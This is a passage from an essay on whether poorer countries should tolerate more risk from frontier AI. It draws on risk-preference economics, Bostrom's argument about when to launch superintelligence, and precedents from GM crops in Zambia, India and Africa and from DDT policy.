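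A better reason to reject γ = 2 for a poor country is that it implies people there value a year of life at only 0.4 years' consumption. Jones notes, following an older argument by the economist Sherwin Rosen, that the figure shouldn't fall below one, since anyone would give up a year's consumption to be alive to have it. With γ = 2, well-being also falls below zero when consumption is under a seventh of the American level, or about $5,700 a year, which implies that an enormous number of people have lives worse than death. Economists chose these formulas to describe rich countries, so an extreme result for a poor country may only mean that the formula doesn't work there. Even with γ = 1.25, well-being falls below zero at about $1,000 a year, so all of the table's figures need care when applied to the very poorest people.

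The last column matters more than the choice of γ. If the poorer country's consumption rises by only 20% while the richer country's doubles, the poorer country accepts less risk than the richer one in every row except γ = 2. To match the richer country's limit, its consumption would have to rise by at least 66% when γ is 1, or 34% when γ is 1.25. Poorer countries have fewer office workers, weaker power grids and less computing equipment, so their percentage gain could well be smaller. Someone could therefore accept the whole theory behind the luxury argument and still conclude that Malawi should be more cautious about frontier AI than Denmark.

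### Experiments with real gambles

The calculation gives both countries the same γ, as though people everywhere had the same taste for gambling. Economists have tested whether they do.

L'Haridon and Vieider's *All over the map* (2019) had 2,939 students in 30 countries choose between lotteries and sums of money. In a typical question, a student chose between a fixed chance of winning about €20 (adjusted for local prices) and a guaranteed amount that rose step by step. The amount at which the student switched from the lottery to the guaranteed money showed what the lottery was worth to them. Afterwards the researchers picked one choice at random and paid it out.

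Students in poorer countries took more risks on average, whether they stood to win or lose. Those in Ethiopia, Nicaragua, Nigeria and Peru were the most optimistic about their chances of winning, and those in Germany, Australia and the United States were the least. India was an exception, with results closer to those of the rich countries.

But students in poorer countries were also more loss averse, meaning that they gave more weight to losses relative to gains of the same size. The estimates imply that a loss counts about 1.6 times as much as an equal gain in a country as rich as the United States, and about 1.9 times as much in a country with a fifth of the income. Building frontier AI could bring very large gains or the loss of everything, so loss aversion would push poorer countries towards caution. These results are weak evidence about risks to life, because the students were making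 choices about €20 and the researchers gave them the money they might lose.

*Growth, entrepreneurship, and risk-tolerance* (Bouchouicha and Vieider, 2019) used a much larger and more representative sample of about 107,000 people in 78 countries. The World Values Survey had asked them how much they resembled a person for whom "adventure and taking risks are important". The researchers tested this question on 455 people in the Indian state of Karnataka, and those who said they were like this person also took more risks in a lottery with real prizes. This suggests that the question reflects people's willingness to take risks with money, even though it doesn't mention money.

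People in poorer countries described themselves as more willing to take risks, but within both rich and poor countries, people with higher incomes did. Bouchouicha and Vieider call this the risk-income paradox. Online surveys show the same pattern in how hopeful people are about AI. In both cases, the pattern is evidence against poverty itself being the cause.

The researchers tested two other explanations. One is that risk-takers had more children before modern economic growth and passed on their temperament, but lost this advantage as countries became rich. The other is that parents raise children to take risks where running a business pays well. The birth data fitted the first explanation quite well, while support for the second was weak. Neither explanation implies that people take more risks when they become poor.

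Culture may matter too. *Risk Preferences Around the World*, a survey covering 53 countries, found that attitudes to risk depended not only on a country's economy but also on how individualistic it was and how uncomfortable its people were with uncertainty. Together, the experiments give some reason to expect people in poorer countries to be more willing to gamble, but little reason to think material need is the cause.

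### Close to the edge

An average also doesn't show what happens to people who can barely feed themselves. The political scientist James Scott argued in *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976) that farmers in Southeast Asia who lived close to hunger preferred a reliable crop to one that yielded more on average, because they could lose their land after a single bad harvest.

Other researchers have argued the opposite. In 2021, the behavioural scientists Benoît de Courson and Daniel Nettle published a model of crime in which people try above all to stay over a "desperation threshold", the level of resources below which they can't meet basic needs. People just above the threshold avoid risks, but those already below it may have good reason to steal, even though stealing usually isn't worth the risk, because success would lift them back over the threshold and failure would leave them little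 worse off.

The two ideas are compatible. For example, two families each need $100 a month to get by, and neither particularly likes gambling. Each is offered a coin toss for $30. The family with $110 should refuse, since losing would leave it with $80. The family with $80 already has too little, and might accept because winning would bring it to $110.

Experiments don't clearly show that poor people dislike gambles more than other people do. In rural India in the 1970s, the economist Hans Binswanger offered villagers lotteries with prizes larger than an unskilled labourer's monthly income. Nearly everyone was moderately cautious when the stakes were high, and wealth made no significant difference. If poor farmers are slower to try new seeds, the cause may be that they can't borrow or insure themselves.

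For frontier AI, the threshold idea suggests looking at who is already below the line. A parent whose child will die without treatment may reasonably accept a large danger for a real chance of a cure. Most people in poorer countries aren't in that position at any one time. They have homes, work and children who will probably grow up, and a catastrophe would take all of that away. Average national consumption doesn't separate the desperate minority from the cautious majority, and a technology whose benefits take ten years to arrive would come too late for most desperate people.

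### Shorter lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that current deaths justify taking a large risk to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical revolution everyone now alive will die too.

His simplest calculation counts only the years that people alive today can expect to live, which average about 40 more. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence would then increase expected life as long as the chance of disaster was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

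The 97% limit depends on treating the thousandth extra year as just as valuable as the first. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, so he also tries a formula in which each extra year adds less value than the one before. The value falls slowly in his formula, so using it in the simple calculation would lower the limit only to about 93%.

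Most of the paper is about when to launch, because waiting lets researchers make AI safer. Under most of his assumptions, the best delay ranges from none to a few years. He favours developing the technology quickly, then pausing for months or a few years to test it before full use, since researchers would learn most once they have the finished system. The best delay is longer if people care less about the distant future, or if the danger starts very high and falls slowly.

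Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He reports that people in poorer countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in richer countries, even though their populations are younger. This gap is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which can exceed 25 years. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore want superintelligence sooner.

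If a successful launch would give people very long lives, waiting another year is worthwhile when it reduces the danger by more than the share of people who would die that year and miss out. Suppose the danger is now 20%. If people have 40 years left on average, 2.5% of them die each year, and waiting is worthwhile as long as the danger falls by more than 2 percentage points a year (2.5% of the 80% who would survive a launch). If people in a poorer country have 35 years left, the threshold is about 2.3 points. Higher mortality therefore makes only a small difference to the best launch date, and safety work that cut the danger by 5 points a year would be worth waiting for in both countries.

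Many early deaths in poorer countries also have causes that doctors in rich countries can already prevent or treat. Clinics, vaccines and clean water would save these people without superintelligence, and existing AI might too. Bostrom accepts that a longer wait could be best if people could expect much longer lives without superintelligence. He leaves aside which countries would benefit most from a successful launch. If new treatments reached Malawi 20 years after Denmark, an early launch would expose Malawians to the full danger, and many of the people it was meant to save would die before the treatments arrived.

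The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's conclusion. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and writes that he is 58 and thinks AI may kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom himself writes, in the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that deciding which timeline is best overall would require considering other important factors.

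### Delay, other people and unknown odds

Most of the limits above compare having a technology with never having it, so they are far too high when the alternative is a delay. Suppose that everyone has 40 years left, and that waiting ten years would remove the danger entirely. People who wait still enjoy the benefit for 30 of their 40 years, so launching now gains them only a quarter as much, and the largest risk worth taking is also a quarter as large. With γ = 1, it falls from 10.4% to 2.6% in the richer country and from 13.6% to 3.4% in the poorer one. The drop would be smaller in practice, because real safety work wouldn't remove all the danger and some people would die while they waited.

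The calculations also assume that each country takes risks only with its own people, but the countries that build frontier AI would be choosing for the rest. If consumption doubles in the richer country and rises 20% in the poorer one, with γ = 1, the richer country would accept a danger of up to 10.4%. It would therefore accept a danger of 8%, which is twice the poorer country's limit. Whether any government should base policy on what people would pay for safety is a separate ethical question.

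Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Including future people makes extinction much worse. In Jones's model with γ = 3, giving more weight to the future cuts the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9%, even when the reward is infinite consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 27% to 91%, because all later generations live longer too. The second result assumes that refusing the gamble means giving up longer lives forever. If people can make AI safer first, later generations will live longer either way and gain almost nothing from haste.

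Jones also notes that in his model, a 10% chance of extinction is equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since both give each person a 10% chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse because it leaves no survivors to rebuild, and they would set the maximum acceptable risk below the model's figure.

Finally, these calculations require a known chance of disaster, and nobody knows it for frontier AI. A government that is unsure should average the possible values, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. This average can be much higher than the most likely value. If the poorer country's government thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the chance of disaster is 2%, and a one-in-three chance that it is 40%, the average is 14.7%. That is above the country's limit of 13.6% with γ = 1, so the government should refuse the gamble, even though it thinks the chance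 of disaster is probably only 2%.

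## Using genetically modified crops as a precedent

Governments have had to make decisions about a powerful technology before without being able to quantify its danger. American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. Scientists give these crops a new gene, often from another species, usually so that they kill certain insects or survive a weedkiller.

People can cite the history of genetically modified (GM) crops both for and against the idea that caution about AI is a luxury. Some poor farmers rushed to buy GM seed, but Zambia's government refused GM maize during a famine. These cases don't contradict each other, because consumers, farmers and governments often wanted different things, sometimes within the same country.

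### What the public thought

The World Risk Poll of 2019 asked about GM food in the same words as it asked about AI. Worldwide, Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) found that 48% expected GM food to mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years, and only 21% expected it to mostly help. These are some of the regional results:

| Region | Mostly help | Mostly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Africa | 43% | 35% |
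| Central and Western Africa | 33% | 35% |
| Southern Asia | 29% | 36% |
| Northern and Western Europe | 18% | 58% |
| Northern America | 26% | 60% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 13% | 61% |
| Eastern Europe | 8% | 74% |

The luxury argument fits attitudes toward GM food much better than it fits representative surveys about AI. Just over 40% of people in low-income countries expected GM food to help, about twice the share in higher-income countries. This expectation was also more common where more people struggled to afford food and shelter. Gallup scores countries on this from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning less hardship. Across 108 countries, the correlation between that score and the share of people who expected GM food to help was −0.56. The poll included people without internet access, so online sampling can't explain the pattern.

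Nuclear power showed a similar pattern. In low-income countries, where electricity is often unreliable, 52% of people expected it to mostly help, compared with 39% in high-income countries. But for AI, the figures were 45% and 44%. People in the poorest countries seem to have been more willing to welcome a technology if it could provide something they clearly lacked, such as food or power. In 2019 hardly anyone could have said what AI would do for a family in Malawi, though Arora could fairly reply that chatbots have changed that since.

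The hardship score describes countries rather than individuals, so it can't show that hungry people were more hopeful than their better-fed neighbours. It also accounts for only about a third of the variation between countries (0.56² ≈ 0.31). The pattern also doesn't hold in the middle of the income range. Latin Americans are much poorer than northern Europeans on average, yet slightly more of them expected harm. The difference seems to be between the very poorest countries and everybody else.

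An older survey found more support for GM crops, largely because of how its question was worded. In 2000 the polling firm Environics International asked about 35,000 people in 34 countries whether they agreed that the benefits of GM food crops "that do not require chemical pesticides and herbicides" exceeded the risk. *Public attitudes to agricultural biotechnology*, a chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reports that about three-fifths of respondents outside the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) agreed, against two-fifths inside it. Agreement ranged from 22% in France and Greece to 81% in Indonesia.

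That question states a benefit and then asks whether people agree it is large. Agreement bias probably also raised the share who agreed. In a follow-up question, more than half of respondents in every country except China agreed that modifying the genes of plants or animals was morally wrong, which is hard to reconcile with such strong support for the crops. *Public Attitudes towards Agricultural Biotechnology* (Hoban 2004), the paper behind the FAO chapter, warns that the choice between "genetically modified organism" and "biotechnology" can change acceptance by 10 to 20 points. Even with the first question's favorable wording, slightly fewer than half of Africans agreed, well below the share in Asia or the Americas.

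Pew Research Center's *Many publics around world doubt safety of genetically modified foods* (2020) covers 20 publics, none of them African. A median of 48% called GM foods unsafe to eat, 13% called them safe and 37% said they didn't know enough to judge. In India, 58% called them unsafe, a higher share than in most of the rich countries surveyed. In Brazil, one of the world's largest growers of GM crops, the share was 49%.

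Indians look enthusiastic about GM crops in one survey and alarmed in another. According to Hoban, over two-thirds of them agreed in 2000 that the benefits of GM crops outweighed the risk. Opinion may have soured over the next twenty years, but the surveys also asked about different things, and a person can think a food somewhat unsafe and still think the crop worth growing. Indonesia's 76% and 14% on AI present much the same puzzle.

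### What farmers did

When most Indians surveyed by Pew said GM food was unsafe, nearly all of India's cotton farmers were growing a GM crop. A gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* makes this cotton produce a protein that kills bollworms, the caterpillars that eat cotton bolls. China approved this "Bt cotton" in 1997 and India in 2002.

Some Indian farmers planted genetically modified Bt cotton before the government approved it. In 2001 officials found thousands of hectares of it in the state of Gujarat, where it had survived a bollworm outbreak that ruined other fields. Farmers resisted when the authorities wanted to destroy it. Within about a decade of legalisation, Bt varieties covered more than 90% of India's cotton land.

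Poor farmers' willingness to plant Bt cotton doesn't show that they like risk, because the seed brought an unfamiliar risk but reduced a familiar one. Growing conventional cotton was dangerous because farmers sprayed it repeatedly with insecticides, often without protective clothing. The agricultural economists Shahzad Kouser and Matin Qaim surveyed Indian cotton growers in several rounds during the 2000s, which let them separate the effect of the seed from the possibility that more careful farmers had bought it. They reported in 2011 that Bt cotton had cut insecticide use by half and use of the most toxic chemicals by 70%, and they estimated that it was preventing several million poisonings a year.

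In a study published in 2013, the economist Elaine Liu directly tested whether attitudes to risk affected farmers' decisions to plant Bt cotton. She had 320 Chinese cotton farmers choose between lotteries with real money, roughly ten years after they first had to decide whether to plant it. Farmers who disliked risk more or gave more weight to losses had adopted the seed later. Those who exaggerated small probabilities had adopted it earlier, perhaps because they overestimated the chance of a ruinous bollworm attack. Liu measured these attitudes years after the farmers' decisions, so good or bad harvests in between could have changed them.

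Her result counts against the idea that need makes people more willing to take risks. These farmers were all fairly poor by world standards and faced the same pest, but some hesitated much longer than others. The cautious ones could watch a neighbour's crop for a few seasons before deciding, though they lost some profit by waiting.

Bt cotton's later record is more disputed. The entomologist K. R. Kranthi and the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone argued in 2020 that its benefits in India had largely faded, since one species of bollworm had become resistant and farmers were spending more on pesticides than before its introduction. If they are right, planting Bt cotton looked like a good decision for several years and then a worse one. Farmers could still respond by changing seed, spraying differently or planting another crop.

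Most poor farmers never had the choice of whether to grow GM crops. By around 2010, developing countries accounted for roughly half the world's area of GM crops, but most of that was in a few countries. In *The Gene Revolution*, Northoff (2004) reports FAO's complaint that companies and governments had invested little in improving cowpea, millet, sorghum and tef, which feed many of the world's poorest people. Seed companies developed what paying customers wanted, and AI companies may well do the same.

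### The maize that Zambia refused

In 2002 heavy rain followed by drought ruined harvests across southern Africa. Zerbe (2004), in *Feeding the famine*, gives the number of people short of food in each of six countries and describes how their governments responded when they learned that American food aid contained GM maize:

| Country | People short of food | Share of population | Response to GM maize |
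|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | 6.7 million | 50% | Accepted it once milled |
| Malawi | 3.5 million | 29% | Accepted it once milled |
| Zambia | 2.9 million | 26% | Refused it, even milled |
| Lesotho | 650,000 | 31% | Asked for milling, then took whole grain |
| Mozambique | 650,000 | 3% | Accepted it once milled |
| Swaziland (now Eswatini) | 250,000 | 26% | Accepted whole grain |

The same share of people was short of food in Zambia and Swaziland, but their governments made opposite choices, so need didn't determine the decision. Zerbe points out that Swaziland and Lesotho depended heavily on exports to the United States under a special trade law.

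The United States was supplying about half of southern Africa's food aid. According to the Institute for the Study of International Migration's *Genetically modified food in the Southern Africa Food Crisis of 2002-2003*, about a third of the aid on offer was GM maize from North America, the cheapest food the Americans could send. The Americans had sent ships before the official appeals went out, and no donor had expected governments to object.

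President Levy Mwanawasa of Zambia protested the loudest. In a 2002 editorial for the science news site SciDev.Net, Dickson quotes him as saying "we would rather starve than get something toxic". His government held a national debate in which nearly all the speakers opposed GM food, though two University of Zambia scientists dissented, according to Times Higher Education's *Debate is 'suppressed' as Zambia turns down GM food* (2002). Zambian scientists said they had neither the expertise to judge the maize nor the money to monitor it once it was in the country.

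So the government sent a team of scientists abroad to find out more. Broadbent (2012), in *The contemporary debate on genetically modified organisms in Zambia*, says that the United States paid for the trip, which took in the US itself, South Africa and several European countries. The team came back with three worries:

- GM maize could cross with local varieties and reduce their diversity.
- Nobody had conclusively settled the questions about toxins, allergies and resistance to antibiotics.
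- If Zambian farmers ended up growing GM maize, Europeans might stop buying the country's baby corn, honey and organic produce.

On 29 October 2002, Zambia's agriculture minister, Mundia Sikatana, told journalists in Lusaka that the country would not take the food. SADOCC's *Zambia* (2002) reports that he justified the refusal by the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm.

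The health argument was stronger than its critics acknowledged. Zambians eat maize at almost every meal and Americans eat comparatively little, so Americans' years of eating GM maize safely didn't prove that it was safe for malnourished people who ate almost nothing else. But a second African team, of about 20 scientists from across the region, made a similar tour in 2003, looked at much the same evidence and disagreed. Sithole reports that they found GM maize posed no health risks different from those of ordinary maize. They still recommended testing GM crops in African conditions before farmers planted them.

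Zambia's neighbours agreed to take the maize if it was milled into flour, which people can eat but not plant. Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe asked the United States to mill the grain, but American officials refused because of the cost. Andrew Natsios, the head of the US aid agency, said, "Starving people do not plant seeds. They eat them!" South Africa then offered to do the milling, and the three governments accepted the flour. Since milling does not remove toxins, they must have been more worried about their fields and exports than about health.

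Zambia refused the flour too. SADOCC's *ZAMBIA* (2003) reports that by January 2003 the UN's World Food Programme was moving the GM grain to Malawi. Broadbent notes that the programme needed 21,000 tonnes of non-GM maize for Zambia and found only about half. The government eventually let milled GM maize into camps that held 130,000 Angolan refugees, which is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that it was poison.

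Some Zambians broke into the stores and took the GM maize, according to *Uganda learns from Zambian GM food controversy*, an article from ENN, a network of nutrition workers. The same article cites a report that most lay people in Uganda, which wasn't one of the six countries in the crisis, thought GM food too dangerous to give even to the starving.

### Who forced the choice

In *Starved for Science* (2008), the political scientist Robert Paarlberg argues that rich countries spread their caution about GM crops to poorer countries that needed the crops more. In his view, Europeans had plenty to eat and little to gain from GM crops, and they passed their dislike on to African governments through aid, trade and campaign groups. In his account of the Zambian case, British supermarkets telephoned Agriflora, a Lusaka company that grew vegetables for export, and warned that GM food aid would put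 its sales of organic baby corn at risk. Agriflora and other exporters then asked Mwanawasa to refuse the maize.

Other evidence supports him. *Zambia's GM food fear traced to UK* (Coghlan, 2003) reports that a Zambian scientist who visited Europe in January 2003 said doubts raised by the British Medical Association had been the main reason for the refusal. Famine still threatened 2.4 million Zambians at the time.

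Zerbe instead blames the United States, arguing that its officials could have offered alternatives to GM maize but chose not to. Kenya, Tanzania, South Africa and Uganda together held more than 1.6 million tonnes of maize, 1.5 times what all six countries needed, and India had 33 million tonnes of grain in store. Buying and shipping such grain would have cost less than half as much as sending it from America. More than half of American grain elevators already separated GM from non-GM maize. He believes the US government wanted African farmers to start growing GM crops in order to isolate Europe in its opposition. American maize exports to Europe had fallen from $305 million in 1995 to $2 million in 2001.

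Zerbe is convincing about the alternatives, but his evidence for the motive is mostly circumstantial. American agencies had sent maize as food aid for decades and may simply have continued out of habit. He also concedes that local politics mattered. By the time the neighbours had settled on milling, forecasters expected a maize surplus in Zambia, and Zambian farmers feared that free American grain would push down their prices. The refusal also brought in more European aid, which made it easier for Zambia to keep refusing.

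Paarlberg's own research raises a difficulty for him. *Genetically Modified Organisms and Southern African Food Policy*, an undergraduate thesis by Leahey (2013), cites his 2006 finding that Europe almost never shut out a country's produce just because its farmers grew GM crops. If so, the exporters' fears were exaggerated. Zambia's maize exports were tiny, worth $2.23 million in 2002, or about 20 cents per Zambian, although the team had been more worried about baby corn and honey.

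On both readings, a poor country was choosing between bad options set by richer ones, and its refusal is weak evidence of how much risk Zambians would accept. The risk worth taking depends on what other food is available. Suppose the loss from eating toxic maize is 100. If no other food is coming, the gain from eating the maize might also be 100, and by the break-even formula a person should accept up to a 50% chance that it is toxic. If other grain will arrive within weeks, the gain might be only 2, and the limit falls to about 2%.

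A minister who expected European aid and a good harvest could refuse the genetically modified maize without caring any more about safety than an American does. A family with no food at home needed the maize whatever the minister expected, so the cabinet was weighing different risks from those facing the people it decided for. The break-in at the stores is the closest thing here to a measurement of what hungry people would risk, and it supports Arora's argument.

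Other problems besides the refusal also kept food from reaching Zambians. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, listed slow donations and poor transport and storage as major obstacles, alongside worries about GM food.

### Poorer governments at the Cartagena talks

Zambia's caution wasn't unusual among poorer governments. Between 1996 and January 2000, they had helped negotiate the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a UN treaty on moving living GM organisms across borders, and most had asked for strict rules.

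The United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay negotiated together as the Miami Group. Most were large grain exporters, and they wanted a narrow treaty that covered seeds for planting but not grain for eating, and that made it hard for importers to refuse a shipment without scientific evidence of harm. Nearly all the other developing countries formed the Like-Minded Group, whose best-known negotiator was Ethiopia's Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher. They wanted the treaty to cover grain as well, to let countries refuse imports as a precaution and consider the effects on small farmers, and to make someone liable for any harm. The European Union took a position between the two groups, but was closer to the developing countries on precaution. The talks collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, when the Miami Group rejected a draft treaty. Countries agreed on a treaty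 in Montreal eleven months later.

The Protocol gave each side part of what it wanted. An exporter needs the importing country's consent before first sending it GM seed for planting, and the importer may refuse even when the science is uncertain. For grain that people or animals will eat, exporters need only say that a shipment "may contain" GM organisms. The negotiators put off deciding who pays for damage, and a supplementary agreement on it took effect only in 2018. The United States and Canada never joined the Protocol. Zambia ratified it in 2004, a year after its cabinet adopted a much stricter policy at home. That policy forbids approval of a GM organism where there is reason to expect harm, "even when there is lack of scientific evidence or certainty".

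The developing countries in the Like-Minded Group expected to import GM crops and wanted the right to refuse them, which is the opposite of what would happen if poverty made governments tolerant of risk. Whether a country exported grain predicted its government's position much better than income did. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay were middle-income countries at the time, but they wanted loose rules because they expected to profit from GM exports.

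That right matters most to a country that can't run its own tests. Dickson counted only four African countries with biosafety policies in 2002: Egypt, Nigeria, South Africa and Zimbabwe. An official without a laboratory can only trust the exporter's tests or refuse the shipment. Abungu and colleagues similarly argue that weak institutions give poorer countries more reason to be careful about AI.

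Paarlberg would object that the delegates represented environment ministries, many of them funded and advised by Europeans, rather than farmers or the hungry. This objection has some merit. Few of the affected farmers had any say in the talks, and Broadbent reports complaints that small farmers hardly took part even in Zambia's own debate. The Like-Minded Group's position is good evidence of what poorer governments will sign but much weaker evidence of what their citizens want.

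### Golden Rice and the African courts

More recently, governments in poorer countries have become friendlier to GM crops, and opponents have taken them to court.

Golden Rice is a hard case for defenders of precaution. Scientists designed it to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, because a shortage of the vitamin can blind or kill young children who eat little besides rice. Its use did not depend on demand from rich consumers. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it commercially. MASIPAG, a network of Filipino farmers and scientists, then brought a case with Greenpeace and others, and in April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit, along with one for an insect-resistant aubergine. The judges reasoned that scientists were not fully certain the crops were safe and that the government had not shown it could monitor them.

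Either reading of the Zambian story also fits the Philippine case. Greenpeace is an international organisation based in Amsterdam, so Paarlberg could call the case another export of European caution. But Filipino farmers were among those who sued, and Filipino judges applied a Philippine legal rule. It is condescending to assume they were only repeating what Europeans had told them.

Kenya's government has changed its policy on GM imports several times. In 2011 its cabinet cleared imports of GM maize to relieve a food shortage. It banned GM imports the following year, after a French study (which the journal later retracted) claimed that GM maize gave rats tumours, and lifted the ban in October 2022 during a severe drought. Both times it allowed imports, people were going hungry, as the need explanation predicts. Opponents sued, and two courts dismissed their cases in 2023 and 2024, but in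 March 2025 the Court of Appeal halted imports again until it could hear the appeal.

Elsewhere in Africa the results are mixed:

- Nigeria approved an insect-resistant cowpea in 2019 and a GM maize in January 2024. Cowpea was one of the neglected crops on FAO's list in 2004.
- In Ghana, a court dismissed a long-running case against GM crops in May 2024, and farmers got their own insect-resistant cowpea that year.
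- South Africa has grown GM maize since the late 1990s, but in October 2024 its Supreme Court of Appeal set aside the approval of a drought-tolerant variety, because officials hadn't properly applied the precautionary principle.

Cabinets in these countries mostly approved the crops, while campaigners and some judges held them back. In Zambia in 2002, however, the cabinet had been the cautious party. African opinion on GM crops therefore depended on who was asked, and when.

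### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

GM crops are a fairly good precedent for everyday AI. A farmer can watch a neighbour try a chatbot first, as with Bt cotton, and can stop using it if it doesn't help. The poll results suggest that people in the poorest countries will welcome AI tools that meet an obvious need, and experience with Bt cotton suggests that many will adopt them whatever the polls show. If AI companies neglect small languages as seed companies neglected cowpea, people in these countries could wait decades for the tools that would help them most.

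The precedent also holds for the politics. Poorer countries are again choosing between products and rules that come from a few rich or powerful ones, and few of them could test a frontier model themselves. A government in that position may ask for strict international rules while its citizens happily use the technology. India's government sat with the Like-Minded Group, which wanted strict rules on GM crops, and approved Bt cotton two years later. These positions are compatible, so Ipsos's figures on public excitement about AI would not rebut an Indian delegate's call for strict rules.

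The comparison fails because a country can't avoid all of AI's risks by refusing the technology, as it could with genetically modified crops. Zambia could turn away genetically modified maize, and its neighbours could have it milled to prevent planting, because grain arrives in shipments and seeds grow only where people plant them. A country can also refuse to buy a frontier model, but that won't protect it from an engineered pandemic or an escaped AI system that started abroad. The more cautious farmers in Liu's study could wait a few seasons to see how genetically modified cotton turned out for their neighbours, but people in Malawi can't do the same with a catastrophe.

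GM crops can be hard to contain. Unauthorised cotton spread through Gujarat, and Zambian officials worried that pollen from a few GM plants would get into everyone's maize. This spread is the closest parallel to frontier AI risk because it can harm people who never chose the crop, and it is also where poorer governments were most cautious. Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe accepted GM maize as food if it was milled, so that it could not be planted. If hunger had simply made them more willing to take risks, they would have accepted whole grain too.

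Zambia's experience is also weak evidence that caution about AI would be a mistake. Its caution about the health effects of GM food does look like a serious mistake in hindsight. Scientists have found no sign that approved GM foods are more dangerous to eat than others, and Pew Research Center cites a 2016 report from the US National Academies that describes a consensus on this among American experts. But seed companies and most of the relevant scientists had said all along that the food was safe, whereas in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A government with no laboratory of its own therefore has a much better reason to hesitate about AI than Mwanawasa had about GM food.

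## Using pesticides as a precedent

Zambia's cabinet refused GM maize over a danger that probably did not exist. Pesticides are a harder test of the luxury argument because they do poison people, and poorer countries still use several that richer ones have banned. Health ministries that kept the insecticide DDT to fight malaria and farmers who spray dangerous products on their crops both seem to have accepted a risk that rich countries refused, but only the ministries clearly did so on purpose.

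### Why the United States gave up DDT

DDT came into use during the Second World War and worked so well against malaria and typhus that people called it a miracle. American farmers adopted it after the war, and use peaked in 1959 at nearly 80 million pounds. According to EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972), use had dropped to about 13 million pounds by 1971, partly because insects had become resistant and better products had appeared.

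In June 1972 William Ruckelshaus, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), cancelled nearly all the remaining uses of DDT. He concluded in EPA's published opinion (1972) that nobody could control DDT after spraying it. It lasted for years in soil and water, collected in fat and passed up the food chain, and had been found in whales far from any sprayed field. High doses had given mice tumours. DDT's makers and the Department of Agriculture replied that workers exposed to much higher doses than the public had shown no harm, and that the substitutes were more acutely poisonous. The official who ran the hearings had recommended keeping the "essential" uses, but Ruckelshaus overruled him on most of them.

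Americans gave up very little when the US banned DDT. About 86% of the DDT they used went on cotton, for which growers had other insecticides, and malaria had disappeared from the country about twenty years earlier. Even so, Ruckelshaus exempted public health uses and exports. He interpreted the Surgeon General's testimony to mean that immediate health needs outweighed DDT's possible long-range harm. The ban therefore did not legally stop countries with malaria from buying American DDT. Exports halved from about 70 million pounds in 1970 to 35 million in 1972, but EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* shows that the drop came before the ban took effect.

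### The exemption for malaria

Health workers spray DDT on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest. It is cheap and keeps killing them for months. In 1996, South Africa switched from DDT to another class of insecticides, the pyrethroids. A mosquito species resistant to pyrethroids returned, and yearly malaria cases rose from under 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. The government brought DDT back and cases fell quickly, although a better malaria drug introduced at about the same time also helped.

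Governments met in Johannesburg in December 2000 to finish a treaty on twelve long-lasting pollutants, including DDT. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 4–9 December 2000* (2000) records that South Africa and Tanzania would phase out DDT only if they could get affordable alternatives. Yet Tanzania wanted the treaty to refer to the precautionary principle, and South Africa supported the principle as long as it didn't compromise public health or sound science.

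Zambia supported it too, two years before its government refused GM maize. It registered to use DDT in 2008 and kept spraying until 2020. Its ministers had expected other grain to replace the maize, but for DDT, Zambia restricted use to malaria control until it had "an effective and affordable alternative", according to *Acceptable Purposes*, the Stockholm Convention's public register of DDT users.

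Governments adopted the treaty in 2001 as the Stockholm Convention. It allows DDT only for controlling insects that spread disease. The BRS Secretariat's *Collective Action against DDT* explains that a country may use DDT only where it has no safer, effective and affordable alternative, and must report its use regularly. Campaigners on both sides were fairly happy. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Lifesaving Chemical Escapes United Nations Ban* quotes a supporter of DDT who called the exemption "a great victory for public health", while the Pesticide Action Network, which opposes hazardous pesticides, welcomed the precautionary language and the incentives to find alternatives.

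Despite the exemption, DDT is no longer widely used. Van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues (2025) report in *DDT* that the world used 6,170 tonnes against disease in 2008 and 369 tonnes in 2023, when only India, South Africa and Zimbabwe still used it. India, long the largest user, said it would stop using DDT in April 2025 but would keep exporting it. A major reason countries switched from DDT was that insects had become resistant to it, as in Ethiopia in 2009, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean they had become more cautious.

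The World Health Organization (WHO) found that DDT spraying in some places exposed people to more than the level of potential concern for health, especially unborn children, breastfed babies and the workers doing the spraying. The argument for keeping DDT is now mainly about money. In an American-funded programme in 13 African countries, spraying cost an average of $7.69 per person protected per year, and van den Berg and colleagues calculate that spraying with the newest insecticides costs 16% to 24% more than spraying with DDT. A health ministry with a fixed budget could therefore protect roughly 116 to 124 people with DDT for every 100 it protects with the newest insecticides.

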